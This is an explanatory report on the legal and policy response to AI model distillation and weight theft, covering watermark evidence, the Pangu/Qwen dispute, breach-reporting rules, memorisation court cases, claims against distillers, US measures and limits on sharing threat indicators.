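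With access to the student model's weights, Sander and colleagues detected the watermark with a p-value below 10⁻⁵ when only 5% of the training text carried it. But Zhu and colleagues cite work by Gu and colleagues, who found that further fine-tuning weakens a watermark learned this way. Someone copying the model could also rewrite its answers before training on them.

A trace of the provider's watermark in a model doesn't prove that the model's developer broke the provider's terms. Customers publish millions of AI-written pages, and a developer that collects text from the web will pick some of them up. The trace is stronger evidence if the provider uses a separate watermark key for a group of suspicious accounts, because text marked with that key should be rare elsewhere. Request logs can then help show who collected the answers.

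### The dispute over Pangu and Qwen

In July 2025, an anonymous group called HonestAGI accused Huawei of building its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B. Both models' weights were public, so anyone could check the claim. The group measured how much the weights in each layer's attention matrices varied, plotted the results from the first layer to the last, and reported a correlation of 0.927 between the two models' curves.

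Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied that it had continued training another company's model. It acknowledged using some open-source code and said it had followed the licences. A developer can use another company's software to run a model and still train the weights from scratch, so acknowledging the code was not an admission about the weights.

Critics also challenged the test by running it on other pairs of models, and reported correlations above 0.8 for some pairs where nobody had alleged copying. If weights vary from layer to layer in a similar way in many models, the curves of two independently trained models can look alike. A correlation of 0.927 is therefore hard to interpret without scores from many unrelated models of similar size and design.

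The method (listed as PDF by Zhang and Goldstein) later identified 99.2% of derived models on LeaFBench at a false positive rate of 1%. But that result doesn't settle the dispute. Pangu Pro MoE has 72 billion weights, so if Huawei started from Qwen, it must have expanded a 14-billion-weight model to about five times its size. Zhang and Goldstein point out that LeaFBench lacks examples of models enlarged in this way. In their own wider comparison, they list Pangu Pro MoE among "models of unclear origin", and they warn that their method is not designed to make direct accusations.

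Huawei could answer the charge more directly with its training records. An independent examiner could test whether the earliest versions saved during training resemble Qwen. To guard against forged files, the examiner could pick two consecutive versions at random, repeat the training from the first with the recorded data, and check whether this produces the second. This would take some computing time and a confidentiality agreement, but Huawei would not have to publish its data or methods.

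## Incident reports, legal claims and shared warnings

An organisation that detects an exposure may have to report it within days, often before it knows how much was exposed. Later it may sue whoever was responsible, or be sued by the people whose text leaked. It may also want to warn other companies, but antitrust and privacy law limit what it can tell them.

### Reporting duties

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to any exposure that includes personal data. Article 33, *Notification of a personal data breach to the supervisory authority*, requires the controller, the organisation that decides how to use the data, to notify the authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights at risk. The notice must describe what happened, roughly how many people and records are affected,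 the likely consequences and the response. The controller can supply these details in stages. If the risk is high, the controller must also tell the people affected, as Thomas Helbing's *Personal Data Breach (Data Breach)* explains.

The theft of chat transcripts is plainly a breach of personal data, but it is less clear whether the theft of model weights is one too. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy authorities, said in its Opinion 28/2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. Whether it is anonymous depends partly on how likely someone is to extract the data. A developer whose own tests recovered home addresses from a model would struggle to argue that a thief who took the weights got no personal data.

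If a chatbot reveals someone's private phone number, the incident may not have to be reported under Article 33 of the GDPR, because the GDPR defines a breach as a failure of security and nobody has broken into a system. The person whose number was revealed could still complain under other parts of the law.

A company that stores or processes data for a controller must notify the controller "without undue delay", but has no fixed deadline. The Board's guidance treats the controller as aware once this notice arrives. If a model host warns a customer at noon on a Friday, the customer has until noon on Monday to notify the regulator. Customers can set a fixed deadline for the host in the contract, and many probably will after Fireworks AI's changing statements this autumn.

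On October 21, 2026, the EU's member states agreed a negotiating position that would extend the 72-hour deadline to 96 hours and change which breaches need reporting, according to Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026). The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reports that each country would also have a single entry point for incident reports. Talks with the European Parliament had not begun at that point, so the 72-hour limit still applies.

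Newer laws cover the most capable models, whether or not personal data leaks:

| Rule | Who must report | Trigger most relevant to an exposure | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 33 | Controllers of personal data | A breach that may put people's rights at risk | 72 hours after becoming aware | In force; 96 hours proposed |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | A serious incident | Without undue delay | Applies since August 2, 2025; the European Commission's power to fine dates from August 2, 2026 |
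| EU Code of Practice | Providers that signed its safety chapter | A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days | Voluntary |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Access to or theft of weights that causes death or injury | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers of such models | Close to California's, after amendments | 72 hours | Due to take effect on January 1, 2027 |

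The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of fundamental rights, or serious damage to property or the environment. A thief who copies a model and keeps the copy secret may cause none of these harms. The Code of Practice, which providers can follow to show that they comply with the Act, fills part of this gap with its five-day limit for reporting breaches, including the theft of weights. It also asks providers for updates at least every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and for a final report within 60 days after that.

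Under this part of the definition in California's law, a provider does not have to report that an intruder has taken the complete weights of a leading model until someone has been hurt. By then, the time when a warning would have been most useful has passed. None of the five rules specifically requires a provider to report unauthorised distillation, which helps explain why most of what the public knows about copying campaigns comes from companies that chose to publish it.

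### Memorised text in court

In November 2025, two courts ruled within a week of each other on whether a trained model contains copies of its training data, and they reached opposite conclusions.

GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, sued OpenAI in the Munich Regional Court over the lyrics of nine songs, which ChatGPT reproduced in response to simple prompts. OpenAI argued that its models store only what they have learned from the whole training set, not particular texts, and that users are responsible for the answers they ask for. The court held OpenAI responsible for the lyrics in the answers. It also found that the model's weights contained the lyrics, because they were in the training data and the answers reproduced them recognisably and at too great a length for coincidence. The court held that storing the lyrics in the weights was legally a reproduction, even though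 they exist there only as numbers. German law allows copying for text and data mining, but the court held that this exception covers the copies a developer needs for the analysis, not a copy that remains in the finished model.

In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the photo agency sued the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion in the High Court in London. During the trial, Getty dropped its main claim, about training, because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. It also dropped its claim about the generated images because Stability had blocked the prompts that produced them. Its remaining copyright argument was that Stability had imported an "infringing copy" by offering the model in the country. The judge accepted that something intangible, such as a model, can be an infringing copy. But she found that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy,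 because its weights did not store Getty's photographs and never had. Getty won only a narrow trademark claim, over images in which the generator had reproduced its watermark.

The rulings differ partly because the courts applied different provisions to different acts, but mostly because the evidence differed. The Munich court had exact lyrics to compare with the answers, while the English court decided on the basis that the weights held no copies. An English claimant would have a very different case with a result like that of Cooper and colleagues, who obtained an entire *Harry Potter* novel from one open model.

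The rulings also give developers different reasons to act. Under the Munich court's reasoning, an output filter would stop infringement in a model's answers but not in its weights, so the developer would need a licence or a model that had not memorised the text. Neither ruling is final. The Munich judgment was open to appeal, and OpenAI said it disagreed and was considering its next steps. In December 2025, the English judge gave Getty permission to appeal on whether the model is an infringing copy.

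### Claims against a distiller

If someone distils a provider's model, the provider has the awkward task of showing that it has rights in text its own customers paid for.

Breach of contract is the most straightforward claim. Everyone who opens an account accepts the provider's terms, which usually forbid using the model's answers to build a competing model. But a contract binds only those who agreed to it. If a data vendor collects the answers and sells them, as Anthropic says happened with SenseTime, the developer that trains on them may never have accepted any terms. The provider also has to prove how much money it lost, and a judgment from an American court is hard to enforce against a company whose assets are in China.

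Copyright is probably the weakest claim against a distiller. Karim (2026), in *Stealing the mind of a machine*, points out that American courts require a human author, a rule confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, and that a model's answer has none. If nobody owns the copyright in an answer, training on it is not infringement. Copyright also doesn't protect methods or functions, and what a distiller wants from a model is much closer to a method than to a piece of writing. In *Lotus v. Borland*, a court refused to protect even the menu structure of a spreadsheet program.

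The providers' own terms add another difficulty. OpenAI's terms transfer to the customer whatever rights OpenAI has in the output, "if any". Customers want this, since a business is unlikely to use a model to write its manuals if OpenAI would own them, but it leaves OpenAI with no obvious copyright to enforce. If an answer contains a memorised passage, the copyright in that passage belongs to the original author, who could have a claim against the provider as well as the distiller.

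Trade-secret law protects information that is valuable because it is secret, provided the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Model weights on a guarded server easily qualify. It is less clear that a model's answers do, because the provider sends them to anyone who pays, and American law expressly permits reverse engineering (working out how a product functions by studying it). Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* calls it a "novel question" whether answers extracted on a large scale count as trade secrets.

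An older case, *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020), helps the providers. A competitor's software had collected millions of insurance quotes from a website that offered them free to the public. A federal appeals court held that taking so many by machine could be an improper way to acquire the database behind them, even though each quote was public. A provider could make the same argument about the collection of 16 million exchanges. Its case would be stronger for hidden reasoning traces, which it encrypts and never intends customers to read.

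Computer-fraud law concerns how someone gained access, so it avoids the question of who owns a model's answers. According to the Just Security article, it fits campaigns that used false credentials to get around access restrictions more directly than trade-secret law does. It would fit poorly if a distiller used a genuine account and only broke the terms of service. American prosecutors who charge people in China also have little prospect of bringing them to trial.

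Many people find it hard to sympathise with the providers, which trained their own models on other people's writing. Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, notes that American AI companies face several lawsuits from media organisations and artists over this. Those lawsuits are legally separate from the providers' complaints about distillation, since a provider that infringed a novelist's copyright can still enforce a contract with a customer. But a provider that calls training on public web pages fair use will have to explain why training on its answers is theft, and will probably rely more on the false accounts and broken terms than on the training itself.

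### The American government's response

On April 23, 2026, the White House's science office issued a memorandum, *Adversarial Distillation of American AI Models*, which accuses foreign entities, mostly in China, of copying American models on an industrial scale. *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (Uren, 2026) lists the memorandum's four commitments: the government will share information about the attacks with AI companies, help those companies coordinate, work with them on best practices, and "explore a range of measures" to hold those responsible to account. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* reports that Michael Kratsios, who signed the memorandum, also wrote that companies that build on "such fragile foundations" should have little confidence in their models.

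Uren thought the plan was reasonable but weak, and similar to the measures that had failed to stop two decades of intellectual property theft. He thought restrictions on chip exports, which the memorandum does not mention, would do more.

The State Department told its diplomats to raise the matter with other governments and sent a formal protest to Beijing. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai gives a fuller Chinese view than the embassy's brief denial. It treats the memorandum as an escalation of technology controls "in the name of distillation" and attributes it to American unease about China's progress, especially with open models.

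In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave defence, energy and intelligence officials 120 days to form partnerships with willing companies against threats that include "malicious distillation attacks". The partnerships may cover threat intelligence, practice attacks, staff vetting and data centre security. Most of these measures would help at least as much against the theft of model weights as against distillation.

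The main bill in Congress is the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. A House committee approved it in April, but in mid-November Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging Congress to pass it. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* goes through its provisions:

- Within 180 days, the government would have to identify the companies that carry out extraction attacks and the networks that supply them with fraudulent accounts.
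- It would publish a list of the attackers, report to Congress 30 days after the assessment and update its findings every year for three years.
- Officials would vote on whether to add each attacker to the Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology to the organisations on it.
- The president could freeze an attacker's property in the United States, but would not have to.

The article defends leaving sanctions to the president's discretion, arguing that a threat is only useful in negotiations if the government can withdraw it. It also predicts that the assessment will show how much distillation contributes to any particular company's models, which is not yet clear from the public record.

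何映辰 (2026) reports in the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 that critics think the bill's definition of the offence relies too heavily on breaches of terms of service. These are private contracts that differ between companies and change often, so a provider could in effect widen a federal offence by changing its terms. The critics want the offence to require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction. They also want a public summary of the evidence against each company on the list. Both changes seem sensible, given that outsiders still cannot check most of the attributions made so far.

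A milder bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, would have NIST write voluntary standards for preventing distillation by entities from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Johnson points out that NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from ordinary sharing of open models.

No Chinese company had been added to the Entity List for distillation by mid-October, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). A listing might not stop the copying. The Commerce Department listed Zhipu in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military, yet Anthropic accused it and other companies of distillation this September. The listing restricts what American firms may export to Zhipu, but someone can get around that restriction by opening an account under a false name.

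A licensing rule that took effect on November 19 may matter more. It aims to limit Chinese companies' access to large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips in data centres abroad. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot AI expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access completely. The article also reports that Zhipu's next flagship model is late, partly because providers have become better at preventing distillation. That would be some of the first evidence from the copyists' side that the defences work, but it comes from one unnamed person, and Zhipu has reason to blame others for the delay.

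### What a warning contains

Copyists move between providers, so a pattern that one provider discovers can save another weeks of work. Security teams exchange such patterns as indicators, short records that other companies' software can search for. STIX, a common format for them, requires a pattern to match and the date from which it is valid, and has optional fields for an expiry date and a level of confidence. An indicator for a copying campaign might look like this invented one:

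| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Pattern | New accounts that send a particular request template, with only the topic changed |
| Supporting details | A hosting company's address range; one issuer of virtual payment cards |
| Valid | November 3 to November 17 |
| Confidence | Medium: the sender linked the accounts by payment and timing, but has not identified the operator |
| Handling | For the recipient's security team only |
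| Suggested response | Investigate before restricting any account |

The expiry date is there because other people will eventually use the same addresses and cards. Account names are poor indicators because the networks replace banned accounts within hours. A request template or a program's timing pattern takes more work to replace, so it stays useful longer.

The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, is the obvious place for this exchange, and some of it happens there. But the Just Security article on the bill cites an April Bloomberg report that members share only limited information about distillation because they are unsure what antitrust law permits.

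Cloud platforms also need to be part of the exchange. When a customer uses a model through one, the platform knows who pays and where they connect from, while the model's developer may see little more than the requests. Both can recognise a campaign more easily if they work together. A stable code for each customer lets the developer report that customer 4,182, for example, looks like part of a ring. The platform can then compare its payment records without telling the developer the customer's name.

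### Antitrust and privacy limits

Antitrust law is concerned with competitors who agree on prices or on whom to serve, and describing a fraudulent network's methods has little to do with either. In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that antitrust should not be a "roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". The Just Security article predicts that narrow sharing would survive a legal challenge, but that cautious company lawyers will restrict it until they get clearer guidance. Its author's organisation has asked the agencies for a statement about distillation like the 2014 one.

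It is safer for providers to share technical facts and decide separately how to respond. An agreement between providers not to serve a certain reseller is riskier because it could look like a boycott of a company that undercuts their prices.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives companies an antitrust exemption for exchanging indicators of cybersecurity threats. The act may not cover distillation, because it excludes conduct that "solely involves" breaking a consumer product's terms of service, and copying a model through genuine accounts fits that description. Distillation that uses false identities or stolen keys is easier to bring within the act. The act was due to expire on September 30, 2026, unless Congress renewed it, so a company should check its current status before relying on it. The Just Security article suggests that Congress could write a new exemption for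 AI security into the distillation bill.

The same act requires companies to remove personal information that is not directly related to the threat before they share an indicator. Under the GDPR, IP and email addresses can be personal data, which a company needs a legal ground to share. Network security counts as a legitimate interest, but the company may share only what that purpose requires. It can usually share a request template with the names removed without difficulty, but almost never a customer's full conversation history.

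Some companies replace email addresses and card numbers with hashes so that they can compare lists without revealing the contents, but this protects less than it seems to. A 16-digit card number typically begins with six or more digits that identify the issuer and ends with a check digit, which leaves at most nine unknown digits, or a billion combinations. An ordinary computer can hash them all within minutes and find the one that matches. Using a secret key in the hash stops outsiders from doing this, but not the companies that hold the key. Private set intersection, a cryptographic method for finding the entries that two lists have in common, is designed to reveal nothing else about either list, but it requires more computation.

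Sharing also spreads mistakes. Suppose five providers each flag 100 honest customers, with no overlap between their lists, and all 500 customers use all five services. If each provider acts only on its own flags, they wrongly close 500 accounts in total. If every provider automatically bans everyone on the others' lists, they close 2,500, and each customer loses access to all five services. An appeal to one provider will not restore the other accounts unless that provider also withdraws its indicator and the rest act on the withdrawal.
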